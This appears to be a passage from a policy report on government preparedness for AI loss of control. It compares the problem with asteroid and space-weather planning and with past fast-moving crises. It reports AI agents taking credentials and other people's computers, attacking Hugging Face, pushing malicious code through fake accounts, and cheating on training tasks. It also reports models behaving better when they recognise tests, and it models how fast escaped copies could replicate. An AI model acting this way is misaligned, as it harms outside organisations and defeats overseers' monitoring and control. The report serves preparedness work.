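| Self-preserving behaviour, such as avoiding shutdown | No report of a model resisting shutdown |
| Unauthorised resource acquisition | Yes: credentials and other people's computers |
| Goal misgeneralisation: competently pursuing an unintended goal learned in training | Plausible: OpenAI traces some of the behaviour to training |
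| Drift: gradual loss of alignment in use | Not tested |

These incidents are hard to place on the institute's warning scale, which runs from 0 to 5, because the scale does not account for tests that harm people outside them. Level 1 covers behaviour seen only in research or controlled tests, which is where the incidents began. But level 4 includes three or more indicators in a single case, strategic concealment and measurable harm, and the Hugging Face attack arguably showed all of these. For an emergency planner, harm to outsiders is a better guide than where an incident began, since a hacked company suffers the same damage whether or not the attack started as a test.

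### What 272 experts expected

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts in late 2025 to rate 24 AI risks. This was a Delphi study, in which participants answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their ratings after seeing one another's reasons. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses by 2030. Loss of control was not one of the categories, but two came close:

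- For dangerous capabilities, such as deception and self-copying, the average estimate was a 21.5% chance of catastrophe under current practices and 12% with pragmatic, cost-effective precautions. This category also includes deliberate misuse.
- For AI misalignment, the estimate was 9% with those precautions, 8 points lower than without them.

All these figures would fall in band 4 of the British risk register, the same band as a pandemic. A 9% chance spread evenly over five years is about 1.9% a year, well above the 0.4% at which the illustrative $20 million plan would pay for itself against a $100 billion loss. But if the plan could address only a fifth of those catastrophes, the relevant chance would drop to just under 0.4% a year.

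The estimates are averages of opinion, and people who specialise in a danger may overrate it. Forecasters in earlier tournaments put the chance between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030, although for a far worse catastrophe, one that would kill 800 million people. Saeri and colleagues' results are good evidence that many specialists take these risks seriously, but weak evidence for any particular probability. The experts answered before the summer of 2026, so their answers cannot show whether the incidents changed their minds.

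### What would change minds

The clearest evidence for writing a plan now would be a model running on computers outside the control of the people responsible for it. An agent that kept working after people tried to stop it, or a similar attack by a model in ordinary use with its normal safeguards on, would also count. The AI Security Institute reported seeing no clear indication of such activity outside testing.

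The case for waiting would be stronger if companies caught the next few incidents within minutes. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity behind its most severe alerts if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If OpenAI published its response times, outsiders could check whether this works.

An absence of incidents would be convincing only over a large number of runs. If a company monitored 1,000 realistic runs and saw no unsanctioned attack, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, 100,000 runs would produce about 300 attacks.

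When Anthropic simulated the Mythos 5 incident, the model took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. Anthropic and the AI Security Institute disagree about the reason for the improvement, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The newer models may be better trained, or they may recognise that they are being tested. Better training would mean that the risk is falling, but if models behave better only when they recognise a test, officials will get less warning from tests.

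Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) provides some evidence that training affects how badly a model behaves. Researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 sets of tasks that it could pass by cheating. In simulations, the model then attacked other organisations' systems and behaved much worse than it had before the training.

METR wants independent researchers to investigate the causes of such incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. They would ask whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's fix would work reliably. If so, the case for waiting would be stronger. They would also ask whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and evidence of that would favour writing a plan now.

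## Whether there would be time to improvise a response

One of the main reasons to plan in advance is that an escaped AI system might spread around the world before officials had agreed who should lead the response. If so, only decisions made before the escape would matter. *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance*, a forum post, points out that AI agents can act with little or no human involvement, so a failure could become a crisis much faster than in other fields. Gruetzemacher also warns that some losses of control could happen faster than people can make decisions.

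The argument for having a plan holds only if the harm grows quickly during the hours a plan would save and officials without one would respond too slowly. A simple model shows when those hours matter, and past emergencies show how well people improvise.

### How much a delay costs

Suppose that the model in the rented-computer case starts as one copy and that the number of copies doubles every six hours. After 48 hours, the number would have doubled eight times, to 256. A plan that let responders act after six hours instead of 48 would leave them with two copies to find.

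Growth like this cannot continue for long, because a large model needs powerful chips, and each new copy has to pay to use them or break into computers that have them. The table assumes the model can reach enough suitable hardware for 10,000 copies. Its numbers are invented, since nobody has reported a model spreading this way.

| Doubling time | Copies after 6 hours | Copies after 48 hours | Time to reach 10,000 copies |
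|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 10,000 | 10,000 | 3.3 hours |
| 1 hour | 64 | 10,000 | 13 hours |
| 6 hours | 2 | 256 | 3.3 days |
| 1 day | 1 | 4 | 13 days |
| 1 week | 1 | 1 | 3 months |

A plan helps most when copies double every hour or every few hours. If they double every 15 minutes, even a response within six hours comes too late to limit their number, and only precautions already in place, such as keeping the model off the internet, would help. If they double once a week, officials could spend two days deciding what to do and lose very little. Available hardware also limits the number of copies. If it could run only 100, doubling every six hours would stop after about 40 hours, so responding on the third day would leave no more copies to find than responding on the second, though the copies could do more damage in the extra day.

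The doubling starts when the model escapes, which may be long before anyone notices. If the number of copies doubles every six hours, a model that goes unnoticed for four days will already have reached 10,000 copies, and a quick decision on the fifth day cannot reduce that number. OpenAI's agents were online for 11 days in July 2026 before an alert revealed them. In a case like that, better monitoring would save more time than faster decisions.

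The number of copies is also only a rough guide to how hard the response would be. One phone call might stop 256 copies in a single customer's account, whereas stopping four copies in four countries could require help from four governments.

### Three fast emergencies

None of these emergencies involved an escaped AI system, but each spread faster than a government normally makes decisions.

| Event | How fast it spread | What stopped it | Recovery |
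|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike outage, 19 July 2024 | A faulty update, live for 78 minutes, crashed about 8.5 million computers | The company withdrew the update | About 99% of affected software back online within 10 days |
| WannaCry attack, 12 May 2017 | Over 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries within a day | A researcher activated a "kill switch" that evening | Disruption to England's health service lasted a week |
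| Flash crash, 6 May 2010 | The Dow Jones share index fell 5.5% in five minutes | An automatic pause in futures trading probably helped | The index regained most of the fall within two minutes |

The CrowdStrike outage began when the security company sent a defective file to customers' Windows computers. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The July 19th Global IT Outages* (2024), the outage grounded flights and stopped some emergency call centres from working. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) shows that the company released new versions of its main software in stages, starting with its own machines, but took no such precaution with the kind of fast-track update that caused the outage.

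Government channels that already existed worked quickly, and nobody had to work out whom to invite. CISA's *JCDC's Industry-Government Collaboration Speeds Mitigation of CrowdStrike IT Outage* (2024) reports online briefings for more than 1,000 federal representatives, though this is the agency's own favourable account. According to the Center for Internet Security's *Monitoring and Support During the CrowdStrike Falcon Outage*, a separate network for state and local governments held an emergency call the same day, where CrowdStrike's chief technology officer addressed nearly 4,000 people. These calls helped with recovery but did not stop the fault, because CrowdStrike had already withdrawn the faulty file. Most customers then only had to restart their computers, while others had to delete the file by hand. CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024) credits customers and partners with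 working around the clock. The developer of an escaped model could not so easily withdraw copies running on other people's machines.

England's health service had a plan for a cyber attack when WannaCry, a program that locks computers and demands a ransom, reached it on a Friday morning. The plan assigned roles, but the health department had not tested it locally. The National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017) found that it was not immediately clear who should lead the response. Hospitals reported the attack to various bodies, including the local police. NHS England, the service's national body, declared a major incident at 4 pm and activated its general emergency plans at 6:45 pm. That evening, a researcher with no official role stopped the program from locking more computers by buying a web address it was contacting.

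Staff improvised much of the rest of the response. The national IT team had no on-call rota, but people came in voluntarily. Email was down at many hospitals, so staff used WhatsApp on their own phones, which worked well. Of the 25 infected trusts that ran acute hospitals, 20 kept treating emergency patients all weekend. Slow instructions caused other problems. Of the 80 hospital trusts affected, 46 were not infected but still reported disruption, in some cases because they had shut down their own systems before any central advice arrived. The National Audit Office concluded that the attack could have caused more disruption if the researcher had not activated the kill switch. People responding to an escaped model could not count on finding a similar switch.

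The flash crash of May 6, 2010 happened too fast for anyone to hold a meeting. Schapiro, who chaired the US stock market regulator, the SEC, testified two weeks later that one share had opened above $40, traded at a penny and closed above $40 (*Examining the Causes and Lessons of the May 6th Market Plunge*, 2010). Regulators already had a rule to halt the whole market, but the 9.2% fall that day was too small to trigger it.

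At 2:45:28 pm a smaller automatic measure paused trading in futures on the S&P 500 share index for five seconds. Selling pressure then eased, prices steadied and the recovery began, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. The timing suggests that the pause helped but does not prove it. People handled work that could wait until the market closed, when the exchanges agreed which trades to cancel, in 326 securities. On 10 June the SEC approved a rule that paused trading in a large company's shares if the price moved 10% within five minutes.

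The exchanges also changed the market-wide halt, which since 2012 has stopped trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 falls 7%. It was triggered on four days in March 2020 as Covid-19 spread, once a second after the market opened. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) concluded that the halts had worked as intended and appeared to calm trading without causing harm. The group consisted of exchanges and trading firms assessing their own system, and the index still closed 5% to 12% down on those days. But the halts gave people time to think, which was their purpose. The exchanges had also rehearsed, in tests they run four times a year. While preparing for one in 2019, they found that they had different plans for reopening after a full-day halt. England's health service had held no comparable rehearsal before WannaCry.

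Automatic measures can also work against one another. In 2010 the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in falling shares while other exchanges did not. Some people thought this drove orders to those exchanges and worsened the shortage of buyers, though Schapiro left the question open. Cloud companies could have a similar problem if one suspended a suspicious account and the model rented servers from another.

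### Agreements drafted in advance

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), from the think tank Chatham House, compares government responses to three cross-border crises: WannaCry, the 2007–08 financial crisis and Covid-19. Mengesha and colleagues cited this research to show that governments build their response networks during crises, but its findings are more mixed. In the financial crisis, central banks and finance ministries used powers and expertise they already had. The British response to WannaCry depended on informal contacts between companies and a new cyber security centre. The international response to Covid-19 was mostly improvised, with no adequate working mechanism to coordinate it. Chatham House concludes that crises speed up the use of existing mechanisms but rarely create new ones.

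Three cases cannot establish a general rule, and the paper mainly assesses whether a crisis leads to lasting international rules rather than whether officials limited the damage. WannaCry did well on the paper's test within Britain, where it led to reforms, even though the response on the day was disorganised.

Chatham House wants governments to draft AI agreements now and keep them ready. Its example is the Kigali Amendment of 2016, in which countries agreed to phase down a group of powerful greenhouse gases. A US-led text was ready years before there was enough political support for it, so countries could agree more quickly when support came. A draft for AI would set out its scope and main obligations, include parts that governments could select to suit the crisis, and rely where possible on existing enforcement bodies. Chatham House also recommends emergency powers that start automatically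 under defined conditions, subject to the courts, and teams of technical experts from allied countries.

RAND's exercises in Europe support the concern about speed. RAND reports that negotiations between countries were too slow during the fictional crisis and that governments depended on whatever the developer chose to tell them.

The Kigali example shows that a draft can shorten a negotiation, but not that countries could adopt one over a weekend. Chatham House would also let governments put off the hardest questions, including limits on sovereignty, until they approve the agreement. That makes drafting easier, but it leaves open whether the host country will shut down the servers when another government asks, which is what responders would most need to know in the rented-computer case. A short arrangement between two cyber agencies for handling such requests might be more useful on the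 first night than an unsigned treaty.

### Slow emergencies and false alarms

The Institute for Security and Technology expects loss of control to emerge gradually, as AI models gain influence over decisions and over social and economic life. If so, governments would have months or years to respond, and a plan built around the first 48 hours could miss the problem.

But a gradual trend can still include sudden events. OpenAI had weeks of warning before the attack on Hugging Face, which took only about three days. Those weeks would have been most useful to people who had already decided how to respond to warning signs. A slow onset is therefore a better reason to take time over a plan than to go without one.

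False alarms are a stronger objection to fast responses. Stock markets have had trouble with them despite decades of practice. In 1998 regulators raised the thresholds for market-wide halts over concern that the halts came too soon and might cause the panic they were meant to prevent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *SEC Approves New ‘Circuit Breakers’ for Stock Trading*. On 24 August 2015, newer rules triggered 1,278 halts in 327 exchange-traded products, which are funds and similar investments that trade like shares. A preliminary SEC study partly blamed trading rules for worsening that day's price swings (The Trade's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility*).

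The cost of a false alarm depends on what it sets off. If an automatic trigger fires wrongly 20 times a year and each false alarm pauses one developer's agents at a cost of $50,000, the total is $1 million a year. If each false alarm instead shuts down part of a cloud company's service at a cost of $1 billion, the total is $20 billion. Automatic triggers are therefore best suited to measures that are cheap and easy to reverse.

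Gruetzemacher generally rules out automatic triggers for shutting down critical infrastructure because a false alarm would be so harmful. A possible exception is when an AI system has already stopped people from coordinating a response. For that case, operators might need standing instructions to shut down if they can't reach anyone in charge. Such instructions would be dangerous, because an ordinary telephone failure during a false alarm could lead operators to black out a country.

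### What to decide beforehand

Officials don't have to settle everything in advance. A decision belongs in the plan if responders would need it within hours and officials can make it without knowing the details of the incident.

| Decision | When to make it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Who may order a shutdown, and who deputises at weekends | Beforehand | Arguing about authority uses up the first hours |
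| Whom to call at developers, cloud companies and foreign agencies | Beforehand | Contacts cost little to collect and are slow to find at night |
| What evidence justifies a brief, reversible pause | Beforehand | An automatic measure needs a threshold |
| How to communicate if email or phones fail | Beforehand | Nobody can announce a new channel over a broken one |
| Which machines to isolate | During the incident | It depends on where the copies are |
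| Whether to shut down critical infrastructure | During the incident | The harm is too great to act without confirming the threat |
| Who pays for the damage, and which laws to change | Afterwards | A few weeks' delay does not help the model spread |

Officials cannot make the decision on critical infrastructure in advance, but they need to prepare for it. They can find out beforehand which hospitals would lose power, how long the generators would last and who has the legal authority to give the order. A minister would still face a terrible choice, but would not have to collect those facts during the emergency.

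## What asteroid and space weather planning shows

Governments already plan for large asteroid impacts and extreme solar storms. An impact could devastate a region, and a storm could disrupt power grids, satellites and communications in many countries at once. This planning shows that officials can prepare for disasters whose worst form no modern state has experienced. But both are natural hazards, so only some of the lessons apply to AI.

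### How asteroids entered official planning

In the 1980s scientists proposed that an asteroid about 10 kilometres wide had caused the extinction of the dinosaurs. The National Science and Technology Council's *National Preparedness Strategy for Near-Earth Object Hazards and Planetary Defense* (2023) describes what followed in the United States. Scientists recommended each step, and a visible event often persuaded politicians to act:

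- After an asteroid narrowly missed Earth in 1989, a NASA report of 1992 recommended finding 90% of the near-Earth asteroids and comets at least a kilometre wide.
- A comet hit Jupiter in 1994, which encouraged Congress to authorise that goal. NASA began its programme in 1998 and met the goal by 2011.
- In 2005 Congress gave NASA 15 years to find 90% of the potentially hazardous objects at least 140 metres wide. Astronomers had found only about 42% of near-Earth objects that size by 2023.
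- In 2010 the White House science office set out what agencies should do if someone discovered a threat.
- In 2013 an asteroid the size of a house, which nobody had detected, exploded over Chelyabinsk in Russia and injured about 1,600 people. A UN office endorsed two international bodies the next year, one to issue warnings and one to advise on space missions.

The first full national strategy for asteroids came out in 2018, 26 years after the NASA report. Officials acted without waiting for an asteroid to destroy a city, but they funded research long before they planned a response. British ministers have also funded research first with AI.

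Searching for asteroids has cost much more than planning for an impact. NASA's planetary defence budget grew from about $4 million in 2009 to about $150 million in 2019, and most of it paid for telescopes and spacecraft. A working group of officials produced the emergency protocols in 16 months. Under the 2023 strategy, most agencies are expected to need only a part-time contact for asteroids.

### Thresholds and roles

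The working group's results appear in the National Science and Technology Council's *Report on Near-Earth Object Impact Threat Emergency Protocols* (2021). All of the thresholds in the protocols are recommendations, including some that space agencies had already agreed on internationally and others for the United States.

| Chance of impact | Other conditions | Recommended action |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1% | Object wider than 10 metres | International Asteroid Warning Network issues a warning |
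| Above 1% | Wider than 50 metres; impact within 50 years | Space agencies start planning possible missions |
| Above 1% | As above, with enough time for a mission | United States considers sending a spacecraft to examine the object |
| Above 10% | Wider than 20 metres; impact within 20 years | Governments start preparing on the ground |
| Above 10% | Impact within 50 years; prevention feasible; serious expected damage in the United States | United States considers deflecting the object or breaking it up |

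According to UN-SPIDER's *Near-Earth Objects*, a page from a UN disaster programme, the surprising damage that an object about 18 metres wide caused at Chelyabinsk led to the 20-metre limit.

Under a further condition in the last row, officials should consider a prevention mission only if waiting for a better prediction would substantially reduce the mission's chance of success. This bears on the argument about waiting for evidence because officials have to consider how a delay would affect the mission as well as what they might learn from it.

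"Serious damage" means about 100 or more American deaths that evacuation could not prevent, or damage that would cost the country more than the mission, which is $400 million to $800 million by the protocols' estimate. The Chelyabinsk explosion cost about $33 million, so a similar event would not qualify. The benchmark is still easier to meet than a break-even test, which would multiply the damage by the chance of impact. With a 10% chance of impact, $800 million of damage would be an average loss of $80 million, a tenth of the cost of the most expensive mission.

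The protocols also recommend who should do what. NASA finds and tracks asteroids and leads any space mission, FEMA leads the emergency response on the ground, and the State Department deals with other countries. The National Security Advisor coordinates. NASA reviews its contact list every year and can warn other agencies without White House approval.

### The 2024 asteroid exercise

NASA and FEMA have rehearsed asteroid threats together since 2013, changing the scenario each time. SpaceNews reported that in the 2022 exercise, a small hypothetical asteroid hit North Carolina six months after its discovery. In the next exercise, in April 2024, about 95 participants had more than 14 years' warning.

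NASA's *Planetary Defense Interagency Tabletop Exercise 5 After-Action Report* describes a scenario in which an asteroid had a 72% chance of hitting Earth on 12 July 2038. The asteroid was probably 100 to 320 metres wide, but could have been anywhere from 60 to 800 metres. The possible impact points ran from the South Pacific across North America to Saudi Arabia. An impact could affect anywhere from nobody to 20 million people, with an average of about 270,000. Astronomers could not observe the asteroid again for seven months.

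Participants drew up three options: wait for the new observations, send a spacecraft past the asteroid for $200 million to $400 million, or spend $800 million to $1 billion on one that would stay beside it. Everyone wanted better information, but senior American leaders predicted that Congress would probably not pay for a mission until an impact was certain, even though the official protocols recommend considering one when the chance of impact reaches 1%. A threshold can start a discussion without securing funding, so it works best when it triggers actions officials already have the money to take.

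Participants in the exercise also found no clear process for choosing between missions. Some thought the international advisory group made the decision, but it only recommends options. Participants had no disaster plan specifically for an asteroid impact, and suggested adapting plans for other catastrophes, since the damage on the ground would resemble that of other natural disasters.

Asteroid planning combines two of the approaches proposed for AI: dedicated arrangements for finding and deflecting the object, and general emergency plans for dealing with the damage. This is an argument for adding a short AI annex to a general emergency plan, but only if someone has prepared the specialised part of the response.

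Governments have tested one specialised countermeasure in space. In 2022 NASA deliberately crashed its DART spacecraft into Dimorphos, a small asteroid that orbits a larger one, and shortened that orbit by about half an hour. This was the first time people had measurably changed the path of an object in space. According to NASA's report on the exercise, the technique has worked only once and nobody has flown a test of any other method.

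### Asteroid 2024 YR4

Eight months later, a real asteroid tested the warning procedure. On 27 December 2024, a telescope in Chile detected 2024 YR4, which had passed Earth two days earlier. *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4* (Borzych, 2025) reports that three centres in the United States and Europe independently calculated about a 0.05% chance that it would hit Earth on 22 December 2032.

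The estimated chance that asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit Earth in 2032 passed 1% in late January 2025. On the evening of 28 January, NASA notified FEMA, the State Department, the Space Force and the White House science office. A day later, the International Asteroid Warning Network's *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032* (2025) put the chance at 1.3%. The UN's space office then notified all member states, the first time an asteroid had met the criteria for such a notice, according to the Global Challenges Foundation's *Near Earth Asteroids*.

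NASA's estimate of the chance of impact peaked at 3.1% on 18 February and fell below 1% two days later. By 24 February it was 0.004%, and the International Asteroid Warning Network ended its alert with its *Final Notification* (2025).

The estimated risk rose and then fell because astronomers learned more about the asteroid's path, which was fixed. Suppose, as a simplification, that the asteroid could cross Earth's orbit anywhere along a line 100 times as long as Earth is wide, with every point equally likely. The chance of a collision is then 1%. If new observations shorten the line to 32 Earth-widths and Earth is still on it, the chance rises to 3.1%. Once the line no longer includes Earth, the chance drops to almost zero. Astronomers understood this and predicted in January that the estimate would probably exceed 1%.

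The procedure worked in difficult conditions. A new American administration had taken office on 20 January, so NASA had to check whom to contact. Wildfires had forced most of NASA's orbit specialists to evacuate, and one of them kept up the calculations from Idaho. The two European centres provided some backup, but the system still relied on very few people.

The international advisory group did not follow its own threshold for mission planning. The asteroid's chance of impact had passed 1% and it was probably wider than 50 metres, but the group decided to wait until late April or early May, when it would have the last observations before the asteroid faded from view. The International Asteroid Warning Network (2025) agreed to issue its next notice if the chance of impact rose above 10% or fell below 1%. Waiting was sensible because astronomers knew when more evidence would arrive and expected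 to lose little time.

Narayanan and Kapoor cite this asteroid as an example of how research can settle an uncertain risk. But nobody can say when research will settle whether AI systems are likely to escape human control.

Scientific American's *A Near-Miss with a City-Killer Asteroid Highlights Gaps in Earth's Defenses* quotes Kelly Fast, NASA's acting planetary defence officer, as saying that "everything happened the way it should". Fast coordinated the warnings, and Borzych wrote his favourable review while working in the same NASA office. The dated notices support their accounts of the warnings, but the episode did not test a response. NASA specialists later calculated that a spacecraft launched in December 2025 could have reached the asteroid in time to examine it, but the engineer who led the study said that nobody could currently build such a mission that fast.

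The case also shows that even a well-organised system can overlook a related risk without assigning responsibility for it. After astronomers ruled out a collision with Earth, the chance of one with the Moon rose to 4.3%. Borzych notes that neither NASA's office nor the warning network had instructions to monitor lunar impacts, although one might have affected satellites. Astronomers kept watching anyway, and the International Asteroid Warning Network's *2024 YR4* page reports that in March 2026 new observations ruled out that collision too.

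### Space weather

Space weather means disturbances that the Sun causes around Earth. The reference event is the storm of September 1859, which disrupted telegraph networks and gave some operators electric shocks. A storm of that size today would hit a society that depends on electricity and satellites. The closest modern example came in March 1989, when a weaker storm left about six million people in Quebec without power for around nine hours.

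Official planning began much later. Britain added severe space weather to its public risk register in 2012, using the 1859 storm as a guide to the worst case, and published preparedness strategies in 2015 and 2021. In the United States, a task force started work on a national strategy in November 2014, according to NASA's *Space Weather Tabletop Exercise After-Action Report* (2025), and the government published it in October 2015. One well-documented nineteenth-century storm and a smaller modern one were enough evidence for both governments. The American strategy took less than a year to produce, but it came 26 years after the Quebec blackout.

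The United States held its first full space weather exercise on 8 and 9 May 2024, nearly nine years after publishing the strategy. The scenario covered every major hazard in an earlier NASA review, according to slides by Cohen (2024), one of the organisers. As the imaginary storm worsened, the participants had too much information to handle, while NASA's experts were trying to work out the danger to astronauts. According to the news article *The US isn't prepared for a big solar storm, exercise finds*, the official report recommended writing message templates in advance, as agencies do for hurricanes.

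The report also found "a critical need" for better forecasting, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *The US Ran Its First Space Weather Preparedness Drill* (2025). It called for more public education, stronger infrastructure, and closer work with companies and other countries.

The most powerful solar storm in more than 20 years then reached Earth on 10 May. The main storm came just after the two planned days of the exercise, although news articles say that it interrupted the exercise. The Space Weather Prediction Center's *After Action Report of the 2024 Space Weather Simulation Exercise* (2025) says that participants had to manage the simulation and the country's real needs at the same time. They could check some of the problems from the exercise against a real storm, though one much milder than the scenario they fear most.

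### Where the comparison with AI fails

| | Asteroid impact | Extreme solar storm | AI loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Estimated for each size of object | Estimated from a short record | Unknown |
| Likely warning | Often years, sometimes none | Usually hours to days | Possibly none |
| Can it adapt to the response? | No | No | Possibly |
| Who has the evidence? | Observatories, which share it widely | Mostly public agencies | Mostly AI companies |
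| Can people prevent it? | Sometimes | No, but they can limit the damage | Yes, through how they build and use AI |

Asteroid planners know roughly how often to expect an impact. The *Reference Sheet* for the April 2024 exercise gives an average interval for each size, starting with one impact a year for an object 5 metres wide. These rates stay almost constant over a human lifetime, whereas any rate for AI incidents could soon be out of date because companies keep releasing more capable models and giving them more access.

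The physics is also settled. When the three centres first calculated the risk from 2024 YR4, their estimates were within 20% of one another. Forecasts of AI catastrophe can differ by orders of magnitude, so a 1% threshold would lead to repeated disputes over whether the risk had reached it.

Unlike an asteroid, an AI model may react to being observed. It may behave better when it recognises a test, so more observations do not always give a more accurate picture of how it would act otherwise. A model might also read a government's contingency plans and change its behaviour in response, which an asteroid cannot do.

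Commercial interests also make voluntary reporting much less reliable for AI than for asteroids. At least 63 observatories and other facilities published more than 500 observations of the asteroid 2024 YR4. An AI company that reports an escape is reporting on its own product, and it may lose customers or face a lawsuit as a result. Outsiders often depend on the company's records to find out what happened.

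Cooperation between countries may also be harder in an AI loss of control than it was for the asteroid 2024 YR4. A member of the warning network's steering committee told Scientific American that countries that "do not get along super well" had discussed the asteroid together. No country had caused the asteroid or had a reason to protect it. A government might be less open about an AI model that its own companies or armed forces had built.

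Governments cannot prevent solar storms, but they can require AI developers to restrict a model's access or delay its release. An AI plan modelled only on plans for natural hazards would therefore put too much effort into warning and recovery, and too little into prevention.

### What AI planners could copy

This division of work would transfer fairly easily to AI loss of control. For the model that copied itself to rented computers, a technical agency could confirm the escape, an emergency agency could deal with any damage, and diplomats could contact the host country. The technical agency should also be able to warn the others without asking permission, as NASA is.

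AI planners would need thresholds based on events instead of probabilities. A confirmed copy of a model outside its developer's computers could trigger a notification, and signs that it was spreading could trigger a search. The first step should require little effort, as it does for asteroids. Two or three asteroids a year reach level 1 on the Torino Scale, which rates impact risks from 0 to 10, and astronomers usually lower them to 0 after further observations. These false alarms give astronomers regular practice, and near misses with AI agents could do the same for officials.

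Regular exercises are also worth copying, as long as someone follows up on the results. The 2022 asteroid exercise identified 11 gaps, and two years later NASA could report progress on only some of them. Varying the scenario helps too. RAND's Robot Insurgency used the same crisis in all four sessions, which made groups easier to compare but left other kinds of escape unexamined.

AI planners could also borrow DART's approach of testing a countermeasure on a harmless target. A developer could place copies of a small, safe model with several cloud companies in different countries, and officials could search for them and record how many they found and how long it took. The copies would not evade the search, so the test would overstate officials' ability to find a model that did. But it would provide a first measurement of how well responders can search for copies and establish that none remain,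 two steps for which they have no reliable method.
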